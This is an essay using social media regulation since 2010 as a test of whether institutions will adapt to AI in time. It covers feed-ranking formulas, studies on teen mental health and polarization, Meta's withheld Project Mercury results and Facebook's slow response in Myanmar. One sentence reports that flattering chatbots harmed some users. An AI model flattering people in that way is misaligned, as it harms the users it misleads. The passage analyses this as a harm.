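# Social media regulation since 2010 as evidence on whether institutions will adapt to AI in time

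## What is being tested, and how a social media feed works

Social media regulation covers the laws, court rulings and company rules that apply to services such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X, where users post material and software arranges it for others to see. For most of the 2010s, these services grew under laws written before they existed. The most important in the United States was Section 230, a 1996 provision that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Laws aimed at the feeds came later, including the European Union's Digital Services Act, youth-safety laws in Britain and some American states, and a minimum age of 16 in Australia.

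Optimists about artificial intelligence (AI) argue that institutions will adapt to it as they did to earlier technologies. Those technologies also did damage at first, but legislatures passed laws, companies changed their products, and people learned new habits. Social media is the most recent large case against which to check this argument. It is a closer comparison than cars or electricity because machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote) is central to both social media and AI. Institutional adaptation here means changes in law, regulation, company practice or social custom that reduce a technology's harms, so a statute that leaves the harm unchanged does not count. Timely adaptation would support the optimists, and late or ineffective change would count against them, unless AI differs so much from social media that neither result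 carries over.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is a well-known statement of a view close to the optimists'. Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, class AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the picture of it as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe a long causal chain between a gain in AI's abilities and any effect on society. In their account, benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to step in. In slides for a 2025 World Bank talk, Narayanan listed laws and norms among the things that slow a technology's spread, and said the whole process takes decades. Institutions may still use that time badly. Narayanan and Kapoor call the reform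 of "sclerotic institutions" much more uncertain than changes in users' habits, and they name social media, along with cars, as a technology whose social effects nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. Their view therefore depends on institutions that react quickly to surprises, and the speed of the reaction to social media is evidence on whether such institutions exist.

### How a feed ranks posts

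A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to each item and orders the feed by those predictions. When users leave most of a feed unread, its order determines which posts they see. Platforms adopted these systems partly because users could no longer keep up with their feeds. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users missed 70 percent of the posts in their feeds (cited in Narayanan, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

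The software predicts engagement, meaning measurable user activity such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. A company may care more about advertising revenue, or about whether users will still be glad of the app next year, but nobody can trace either of those back to a single post. Companies can measure engagement with every post, so they use it as a proxy. They differ in which kinds of engagement they predict. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them. The site filled with clickbait thumbnails, so YouTube switched to expected watch time.

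The ranking takes five steps.

1. Gather candidates. Scoring every post for every user would take far too long, so a fast, rough filter first cuts the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand posts.
2. Predict each action. For every candidate, a machine-learned model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on.
3. Multiply each probability by a weight, a number that the company's staff set by hand and that fixes how much the action counts.
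4. Add the results. The total is the post's score for that user.
5. Sort the candidates by score, highest first.

As a formula:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The sum includes every action the model predicts. In an invented example with only two actions, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
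| Post A | 10% | 1% | (1 × 0.10) + (15 × 0.01) = 0.25 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | (1 × 0.04) + (15 × 0.03) = 0.49 |

Post B goes first, though it is predicted to get fewer than half as many likes as A. If both actions had a weight of 1, A would go first, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.07. B moves ahead once a comment counts for more than three times as much as a like. Changing one weight can therefore reverse the order of the two posts even when the predictions stay the same. Platforms often change these weights, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* (2023), and Facebook made large changes to its own in 2018 and 2020.

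The real weights are public for X, formerly Twitter. In March 2023 it became the first major platform to publish its formula. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like", 2026), in the Russian trade press, reports that X released the working weights of its current system on 13 August 2026. X says that one model scores posts from accounts the user follows together with posts from everywhere else. JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026) explains the rest of the code. A few thousand candidate posts go in, 50 remain after scoring, and 35 are shown to the user. The model predicts about sixty actions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234.

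Those last figures are weights that multiply the predicted chance that this viewer will like or report the post. The number of reports the post has already received does not enter the formula, so the claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is wrong. Reports are rare, so the predicted chance of one is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the score noticeably. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report lowers the score by 0.234, a little under half of what a certain like would add.

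X then adjusts the total score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 percent, so that one busy account does not fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 percent. The list of actions that count towards the score also changes over time. In 2023 Narayanan thought it was good that Twitter's formula seemed to leave out how long a user would pause over a post, because rewarding pauses promotes material that people stare at but would never choose to share. The 2026 formula includes pause time, with a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second.

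The probabilities come from records of past behaviour. The model predicts a user's response to a post from the responses of similar users to similar posts, with similarity measured largely by what people have engaged with before. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. The person's stated age or home town adds little to predictions based on a record that long.

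The system's individual predictions are poor. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts it recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5 percent. But across millions of users, it is good at finding both the videos that will appeal to a huge audience and the obscure ones that suit a few people. It promotes whatever drew a response from people with similar histories, and nobody programmed it with a theory of what hooks people. An angry video that a viewer later regrets watching can produce the same data as one the viewer was glad to have watched.

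This limits what outsiders can learn from published code. Twitter's 2023 release left out the trained models because they would have exposed users' private data. The code also did not include the weights, which the company published separately. Even with the code, models and weights, a regulator would not know how the feed affects people, because the effects come from users and software reacting to each other over months. Measuring those effects takes experiments, and the companies control the means of running them.

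### From friends' posts to recommended video

In July 2010 Facebook announced that it had 500 million users. Instagram launched later that year as an iPhone app and took two and a half months to reach one million users. In September 2025 its owner, Meta, said Instagram had 3 billion monthly users.

What those people see has changed as much as their number. Narayanan distinguishes three ways a post can reach people. In a subscription model, it reaches its author's followers. In a network model, those followers can pass it on, and it may spread far beyond them. In an algorithmic model, software shows it to the people it predicts will be interested, regardless of who follows whom. Real services mix these models, but over two decades they have moved from subscription to network to algorithmic.

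In 2010 Facebook ranked posts with a formula that staff had written by hand, based on how close two users were, the type of post and its age. A machine-learning model soon replaced it. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, the same year ByteDance launched TikTok, whose main feed depends very little on whom the user follows. TikTok's success then pushed Facebook and Instagram to base their feeds less on whom users follow.

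In November 2025, the federal judge James Boasberg found in an antitrust case against Meta that users spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram viewing posts from friends. They spent most of their time on both apps watching video, and a growing share of it was short clips from accounts they did not follow.

The change gave companies much more control over what people see. A search engine has to respond to the words someone typed, and a feed of friends' posts can show only what friends have posted, but a feed of recommended video can draw on everything on the service. The change also made views more uneven across an account's posts. Narayanan cites a 2022 study in which the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos drew 76 percent of its views, and the most popular one had on average 64 times as many views as the account's median video. The changing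 product was also hard for lawmakers to regulate, since a rule drafted in 2012 for a network of friends would have had to cover something quite different ten years later.

### What counts as adapting in time

Adaptation lag is the time from the first credible public warning of a harm to the response. Since "response" can mean several things, it takes four dates to pin the lag down:

- credible warning: someone with evidence states publicly that the product is doing a particular harm;
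- binding rule: a law or order obliges companies to do something about it;
- first enforcement: a regulator or court penalises a company under the rule, or makes it change;
- measured change for users: data show that the harm, or people's exposure to it, has fallen.

Suppose someone warns of a harm in 2015, a law passes in 2020, the first fine follows in 2023, and the harm measurably falls in 2025. The lag is five, eight or ten years, depending on whether we count to the law, the fine or the fall in harm, and each count is legitimate. These events can also happen in a different order. A company that changes its feed's ranking weights after bad press can improve things for users with no rule in force, and it can reverse the change just as freely. A law can also be binding for years before users notice any difference.

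Deciding when institutions were first warned about a harm is prone to hindsight bias, because there are always many warnings, and counting only the ones that came true makes institutions look slower than they were. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2025 that AI manipulation of elections, which many people had predicted was imminent, had not happened, while the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers. A legislature that acted on the most prominent warning would have written a law for the wrong problem.

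Measured change is the hardest of the four to establish. Companies test a new feature by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. They rarely run a test for as long as six months, and short tests can mislead. In one of its longer tests, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. This method also can't detect harm to a whole society, because the comparison group lives in the same society. As of 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which major platforms had examined the effects of their own algorithms.

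Whether a response is timely depends on whether the harm can be undone, so no single number of years works as a cutoff. If a feed wastes people's evenings, a rule that comes five years late means five years of wasted evenings, and then the loss stops. No later rule can reverse a death, so each year of delay adds to a permanent total. For a single disaster on a large enough scale, the average delay hardly matters, because the safeguard has to be in place beforehand.

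Kapoor and Narayanan describe a case of recoverable harm in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, until better browsers, quicker patching and rewards for reporting flaws improved the defences. The improvements came late, but that was mostly good enough because a business can restore a website. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption gives less protection against deliberate misuse of AI, since an attacker need not wait for organisations to rearrange their work. They propose building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. This takes ordinary policymaking of a kind that they say the US federal government does badly. *Radical Optionality*, which takes seriously the prospect of transformative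 AI within ten years, warns that governments need years to build such capacity and cannot wait until the technology has arrived.

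## What research has found about harm from social media

A government that takes five years to act on a proven harm has failed the people exposed to it, but the same delay may be prudent if the harm is doubtful, since a hasty rule could restrict millions of people for nothing. Measuring the adaptation lag therefore requires judging when the evidence became good enough to act on. Researchers still disagree about this for the best-known charge against social media, that it makes teenagers depressed. Britain's Chief Medical Officer reviewed the research in 2019 and found it too weak to guide policy, according to the University of Cambridge's announcement of a follow-up project. The commentary *Safeguarding youth in the smartphone era* argues that demanding definitive proof of cause has held policy back.

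Some harms don't require such proof, including bullying, drug sales and sextortion, in which someone obtains intimate images and threatens to publish them. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, call these direct harms. In 2022 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, was receiving about 10,000 user reports of sextortion a month. Arturo Béjar, who later became a whistleblower, led an internal survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users, in which 13 percent of those aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents experience such harms every year. The scientific doubts are about indirect harm, meaning whether ordinary use gradually makes people more anxious, depressed or hostile to their political opponents, so they can't excuse a slow response to direct harms.

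### The dispute over teenage depression

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and the psychologist Jean Twenge first point out that depression, anxiety and self-harm among teenagers began to rise in the United States and several other Western countries in the early 2010s, just as smartphones made social media available all day. Twenge also emphasizes lost sleep. According to WNYC's *The truth about teens, social media and the mental health crisis*, the share of American 10th and 12th graders who slept seven hours or less rose from a third to nearly half between 2010 and 2021.

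Many other things changed in those years, so Haidt and Rausch add evidence about individuals. In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. In a study that followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy use predicted later symptoms. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that mental health worsened where high-speed internet arrived, most of all among young people. Haidt and Rausch found one study with the opposite result, which covered American broadband from 2000 to 2008 and attributed the improvement in mental health mainly to better local economies.

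Haidt and Rausch also argue for using the civil standard of proof, which asks only which side is probably right, rather than the criminal standard, which requires near certainty. Their reason is that the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. If governments restrict social media and it turns out to be safe, children will have waited until 16 for an account, whereas millions of children will be harmed if it is dangerous and governments do nothing. Someone could accept this argument for restrictions and still doubt that social media caused the rise in depression since 2012. Haidt and Rausch treat that as a separate, harder question, though they answer yes to it as well.

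Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* for *Nature*. Odgers's main objection in the review, *The great rewiring* (Odgers, 2024), is that hundreds of researchers have looked for effects as large as those Haidt claims and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". Odgers reads studies that follow the same children over time as showing that young people who already have problems use social media more, or use it differently. An analysis of 72 countries found no consistent link between well-being and the spread of social media. Odgers fears that blaming the apps will draw attention away from the real causes, but also wants considerable reforms to the platforms. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies Odgers cited do not show that causation runs only from distress to social media use, and that more recent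 studies often find it running from use to distress, or both ways.

Researchers disagree partly because they use different statistics. A correlation describes everyone in a sample, most of whom are not extreme users, while a doubled risk compares the heaviest users with the lightest, so the same data can show both a small correlation and a doubled risk. In March 2026, Samantha Teague and colleagues published a review of 153 studies that followed children over time. It found correlations of 0.09 to 0.21 between social media use and problems such as depression and self-injurious thoughts, according to HealthDay's *Digital media tied to risks for child, adolescent mental health and development* (2026). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so social media use accounted for about 1 to 4 percent of the variation in these problems.

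Two psychologists interpreted that result differently in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*. Chris Ferguson of Stetson University thought effects this small might only reflect flaws in the studies. Amy Orben of Cambridge thought the review strengthened the case that social media might do harm, but noted that most of the studies could not rule out that struggling children turn to social media, or that something else, such as a difficult home life, causes both the heavy use and the distress.

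Orben also directed *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026), a review for the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its panel of 14 scholars found the same small, consistent correlation, but rated only one of the seven earlier reviews it examined as high quality. It found no experiment that had cut social media use among healthy adolescents and measured the effect on their mental health. Orben is now helping to run such an experiment in Bradford. The panel also found no reviews of how time spent with AI chat applications affects adolescents' mental health.

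Andrew Przybylski of the Oxford Internet Institute has criticised how official bodies summarise this research. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compares three American reports from 2023 and 2024. The Surgeon General urged policies that further limit children's access. The National Academies of Sciences concluded that the research did not show social media changing adolescent health across the population, and cautioned against strict age limits. The American Psychological Association called social media neither inherently beneficial nor inherently harmful. All three bodies cited similar kinds of research, yet less than 1 percent of their sources overlapped. A legislator seeking scientific advice in those years would have received different advice depending on which body they asked.

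### Facebook's arrival at college, and payments to leave it

Correlations can't settle which way the causation runs, so the most useful studies are those in which something other than the user's own mood decided who had access. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other American colleges in batches until September 2006, when it opened to the public. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this staggered arrival as a natural experiment. They combined the dates for 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey that ran from 2000 to 2008. In its simplest form their comparison is:

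effect = (change at colleges that gained Facebook) − (change over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same)

The subtraction removes permanent differences between colleges and anything that affected all students alike, such as a bad job market, but not a separate cause that affected the early colleges just as Facebook arrived. Those colleges were more selective and their students had worse mental health to begin with, so Braghieri and colleagues also tested whether the groups' mental health was already diverging before Facebook arrived.

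Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, which is small compared with how widely people's scores vary. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this equals a rise in the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent, or about 22 percent of the effect that losing a job has on mental health. The effect grew with time on the platform, over a period of up to two and a half years, and was larger for students who lived off campus or came from poorer families. Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook made it easier for students to compare their lives unfavourably with their classmates'.

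The early version of Facebook in this study barely resembles what teenagers use now. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that it had profiles and friends but no feed of content. The study's result is therefore weak evidence about recommended video. The result also complicates the case against recommender systems, because if students were harmed by comparing themselves with classmates in 2005, a law on how feeds rank posts would not have protected them.

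Researchers have also paid people to stop using social media. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reported that well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations in a sample of about 1,600. Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with Meta's cooperation, described in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults, and offered a randomly chosen 27 percent $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

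Participants who left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. Those who left Instagram gained 0.041, which did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 from leaving Instagram, which fits public worry about young women, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

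A gain of 0.060 standard deviations would move a person from the median to above 52.4 percent of users. Averaged over both apps and all three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so leaving Facebook had about a fifth of that effect. One user would hardly notice the change, but WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* cites a counterargument from the research group HLI that even 0.09 standard deviations adds up to substantial harm when it applies to millions or billions of young people.

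Phone records show that participants who left Instagram spent all the time they gained on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it that way. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of replacing one app with others, including TikTok and YouTube. A person who gave up social media altogether might benefit more.

Other experiments have found larger effects. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a meta-analysis from June 2026, pools 35 randomised experiments with 7,160 participants, most of them college-aged and most restricted for one to three weeks. Depressive symptoms improved by 0.22 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. The effects may be larger because cutting back on several apps helps more than giving up one. But the experiments averaged only about 200 participants, and small studies produce erratic results, and journals tend to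 publish the most striking ones. Participants also know they are cutting back and may expect to feel better. The 2020 experiments share this problem, although their control group also gave up the app for a week. The 2020 figures are more reliable for the effect of giving up a single app.

Estimates for whole populations depend heavily on which effect size is used. Haidt and Rausch calculate that if young adults cut their social media use for two weeks, clinical depression among them would fall by about a third. They take a well-being scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, count scores below 41 as probable depression, and raise everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations. This lowers the share of people scoring below 41 from 7.7 percent to 5.0 percent. If scores rise by 0.060 standard deviations, the effect of leaving Facebook, the share falls only to 6.8 percent, a drop of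 about a tenth. Both calculations assume that a gain over a few weeks would last and that everyone would gain equally.

The *World Happiness Report* that included Haidt and Rausch's chapter also contains a comparison that favours their critics. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those who feel they belong at school and those who don't is four times the gap between light and heavy users of social media, according to the summary in Commbox's *World Happiness Report 2026*. These are correlations too, but they suggest that a government worried about unhappy teenagers could also look at factors other than social media.

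### Ranked feeds and political hostility

Experiments on politics mostly measure affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the other party's supporters. Researchers ask people to rate each party from 0 to 100 on a "feeling thermometer" and calculate the gap between the two ratings. In the United States, that gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the past few decades.

Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta during the 2020 election, replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment, run on X in 2023 without the company's help, which switched some users from the ranked feed to the chronological one and others from chronological to ranked. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to raise or lower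 posts in X's ranked feed that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended that method to three platforms and tested five new rankings. Some promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one inserted news from credible sources.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants and length | Effect on the gap between parties |
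|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, 2020 | Facebook and Instagram, ranked to chronological | More than 20,000 on each platform, three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | X, ranked to chronological and the reverse | 4,965, seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | X, hostile posts moved up or down | 1,256, ten days | 2.1 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues, 2024–25 | Facebook, Reddit and X, five new rankings | 9,386, six months | 1.5 degrees (about 0.03 standard deviations on a wider index) |

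The results differ partly because the experiments changed different things. A chronological feed removes all the effects of ranking, good and bad. In the 2020 experiment, users on chronological feeds saw less uncivil material on Facebook but more posts from untrustworthy sources, and these changes may have cancelled each other out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of posts they suspected of increasing hostility. On this evidence, a law requiring chronological feeds would have had little effect on hostility between the parties, while a change aimed at hostile posts would have reduced it a little.

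Gauthier and colleagues add another reason, that turning off a ranked feed may not undo its effects. People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events by about 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Moving people the other way had no detectable effect on their opinions. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch. This could explain why the 2020 experiment found nothing, since its participants had already spent years with a ranked feed. However, the people who moved to the ranked feed came from the quarter of X users who had been using the chronological one, and they may respond to ranking differently from other users.

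The findings also depend on which outcome a study measures. Neither switch on X affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. Opinions on current news probably change faster than loyalties people have held for decades.

Even the largest of these effects is modest. A change of 2.1 degrees equals about three and a half years of the long-term trend, but Stray and colleagues found no larger change in a far longer trial. That suggests the benefit does not keep growing over time, though they could alter only desktop feeds, and participants' phones still showed the usual ones. They found no effect on well-being or support for political violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. A company could apparently have achieved this small reduction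 in hostility with very little loss of business.

### What experiments on individuals miss

All of these experiments changed the feeds or accounts of scattered individuals while their friends kept using the apps as before. A teenager who quits alone may lose touch with friends who still arrange everything on Instagram, so the experiment can pick up harm from isolation along with any benefit of leaving. Haidt and Rausch cite a 2023 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, who asked American students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When told to imagine that most others on their campus would quit too, the students would on average have paid to make it happen. Braghieri and colleagues measured whole campuses, and their estimate is about 40 percent larger than the one from the 2020 Facebook experiment. That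 is consistent with a group effect, although the product and the people also differed. Australia's minimum age offers a more direct test because it applies to a whole age group at once.

Even the largest of these trials are too small to detect rare, severe harms. Suppose that an app contributes to one death a year for every 100,000 users. In a six-week experiment with 20,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be 0.02, so the experiment would almost certainly record none. Across 40 million users, the same rate means 400 deaths a year. Evidence of such harms has to come from coroners, police, user reports and the companies' own records. The British panel warned that public debate often confuses harm to individuals with average effects on a population, and an average effect near zero is compatible with serious danger to a few people.

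Another problem is that the deactivation experiments lasted only weeks, while the people in them had used the apps for years. A month off the apps in adulthood shows little about how growing up with a feed from the age of 11 affects someone. Gauthier's team told PsyPost, in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, that researchers rarely have the money or the opportunity to observe people for more than a couple of weeks. In laboratory studies such as *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), researchers can watch a ranking and its audience influence each other over repeated rounds, but only on an artificial platform.

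The people studied were also older than those covered by the laws that followed. Both of Allcott's experiments recruited adults, and Braghieri and colleagues studied undergraduates, but parliaments have been using this evidence to set rules for children under 16.

### Who holds the data

Many of these gaps exist because outsiders need the companies' data or permission to do the research. The best-known loss is CrowdTangle, a tool journalists and academics used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which had owned it since 2016, closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement was open to approved academic and non-profit researchers but not to most newsrooms. X had ended free access to its data the year before. EU law now gives approved researchers a right to some platform data. Elsewhere, researchers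 have turned to browser extensions like those Piccardi and Stray used. These work without a company's consent but can't reach the phone apps where people do most of their scrolling.

Companies also have results they don't publish. In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran a deactivation study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents that American school districts obtained by suing the company. In a court filing described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the districts allege that Meta then called off further work and blamed the findings on the "existing media narrative" about the company. According to Haidt and Rausch, one employee warned that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's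 silence about cigarettes.

Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said in a statement carried by MTV Lebanon that the company stopped the study because the method was flawed. In a fuller explanation quoted by Legal Reader, he said that Mercury was a pilot to test whether the design could overcome participants' expectations, and that it could not. The objection is fair, since people who believe Facebook makes them miserable will tend to report feeling better without it, but Meta could reasonably have published the results with that caveat.

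Publication in 2020 would not have transformed the science, because independent researchers had been running similar experiments since at least 2016, and a week without Facebook is weak evidence of how Instagram affects teenage girls. But the filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Legislators were weighing whether the evidence justified a law, and they did not know that the company had run such an experiment or what it had found.

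The 2020 election experiments were arranged differently. The academics who worked with Meta on them were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Even so, the findings on users' emotional state came out in April 2025, four and a half years after the experiment ended. Mercury's results became public that November, through the lawsuit. The British panel has suggested a faster route. Companies constantly test new features on their users, so regulators could explore requiring them to measure mood or well-being during those tests and share the aggregate results.

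## What the companies did on their own, from Myanmar to 2025

Self-regulation can be the fastest form of adaptation, since a company can change a ranking weight in a day while a parliament may need years to pass a law. Facebook's conduct in Myanmar is the worst case on record of a company failing to act that quickly.

### Myanmar

In 2012 only 1.1 percent of Myanmar's people used the internet. The government then opened the phone market to competition, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and mobile operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. By 2018 Facebook had 18 million active users in a country of about 50 million, and many people used no other site. Reuters' investigation *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) reports these figures and traces who had warned the company and when.

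The warnings were about hatred of Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. Clashes there in 2012 killed scores of people and displaced 140,000. In myanmarinternet.info's *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), local campaigners write that they began trying to alert Facebook in 2012. In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker studying at Stanford, took the problem to a Facebook vice president, Elliott Schrage. Callan says he introduced her to colleagues who worked on internet access and on relations with civil society, but to nobody who could deal with the problem.

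In July 2014 two men died in riots in Mandalay after a false rumour of rape spread on Facebook and elsewhere. The government could not reach the company at first, and briefly blocked the site. In May 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon, gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters about how people were using the site to stir up hatred. He told Reuters that the company had been warned "so many times".

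Facebook had almost nobody who could read posts in Burmese. It had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014, a contractor in Dublin, and about four by 2015, for 7.3 million users in Myanmar. Reviewers in Manila handled Burmese posts in English, and one recalled answering that he or she did not know the language. The form for reporting a post was also in English. Software helped little, partly because most people in Myanmar typed in a non-standard font encoding. As late as 2018, Facebook's translation tool turned a Burmese call to kill every Muslim in the country into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

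Hiring more reviewers would have cost Facebook very little. Reuters found that contractors in Kuala Lumpur who reviewed posts from Asian countries earned about $850 to $1,000 a month. At $1,000 a month, 100 reviewers would earn $1.2 million a year, less than a hundredth of 1 percent of Facebook's 2017 profit of $15.9 billion.

On 25 August 2017, three years and nine months after Callan's meeting, Rohingya militants attacked security posts, and the army responded with what it called clearance operations. UN investigators accuse the army of killings, mass rape and arson. About 700,000 Rohingya fled the country.

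Facebook then moved quickly. It had about 60 people reviewing Myanmar's posts by June 2018 and 99 native speakers by November. In August it banned the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and the military's television network, along with pages and accounts that, according to CyberScoop, almost 12 million people followed. In November its policy manager Alex Warofka conceded that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using Facebook to incite violence. Warofka also reported in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) that, of the hate speech Facebook acted on in Myanmar, its own systems now found 63 percent before any user complained, up from 13 percent at the end of 2017.

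That percentage leaves out the hate speech Facebook never found. In August 2018 Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Muslims that were still online, some of which had been up for six years. In an interview that spring, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had credited the company's systems with catching incendiary messages the previous September. Six Myanmar organisations replied that they, not Facebook's systems, had caught the messages, and Zuckerberg apologised.

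### What Facebook contributed to the violence

There is firm evidence that Myanmar's army spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook while it was attacking them. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that gathers evidence for prosecutions, examined material posted on 43 Facebook pages between July and December 2017 and found thousands of hateful posts (*Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook*, 2024). The pages shared administrators and internet addresses, and often posted the same material within minutes of each other. The investigators concluded that the pages formed one network with clear ties to the military. Facebook removed all 43 in August 2018, 37 for hiding who ran them and only six for human rights violations.

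How much violence those posts caused is unknown. Marzuki Darusman, who chaired a separate UN fact-finding mission, told reporters in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role", meaning that it had contributed substantially to public acrimony and conflict, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission was more guarded in its written findings that September. It called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate and the company's response "slow and ineffective", but left it to an independent investigation to determine how far posts had led to real-world violence. Facebook had repeatedly brushed off the mission itself when it reported calls for the murder of a human rights worker, according to The Intercept (2018).

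Facebook had also paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its part in the crisis, and let BSR control the text. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) linked posts to offline violence but described the relationship as "not fully understood". It also credited Facebook with a large expansion of free expression in a country just emerging from military rule. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a critique in Opinio Juris, argued that BSR had avoided the hard questions raised by the UN mission.

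The mission's own evidence suggests that the army did not need Facebook to start its campaign. The army airlifted soldiers from two divisions into Rakhine in early August 2017 and armed local men, which took planning. Facebook more plausibly influenced the wider public, some of whom joined in the looting and killing and many of whom accepted it. Rohingya refugees who sued the company in late 2021 allege that it played a larger role. The Jakarta Post (2024) reported that they are seeking $150 billion for its failure to stem the hate speech.

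Researchers know least about the recommender system itself, as distinct from the pages and posts it ranked. The advocacy group Human Rights Myanmar recently spent months trying to measure whether platforms' software amplifies hatred in the country, but gave up because the companies release too little data. Even without this evidence, Facebook had good reason to hire Burmese speakers in 2014, because its rules already banned dehumanising attacks on ethnic groups and it lacked the staff to enforce them.

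### The 2018 ranking change

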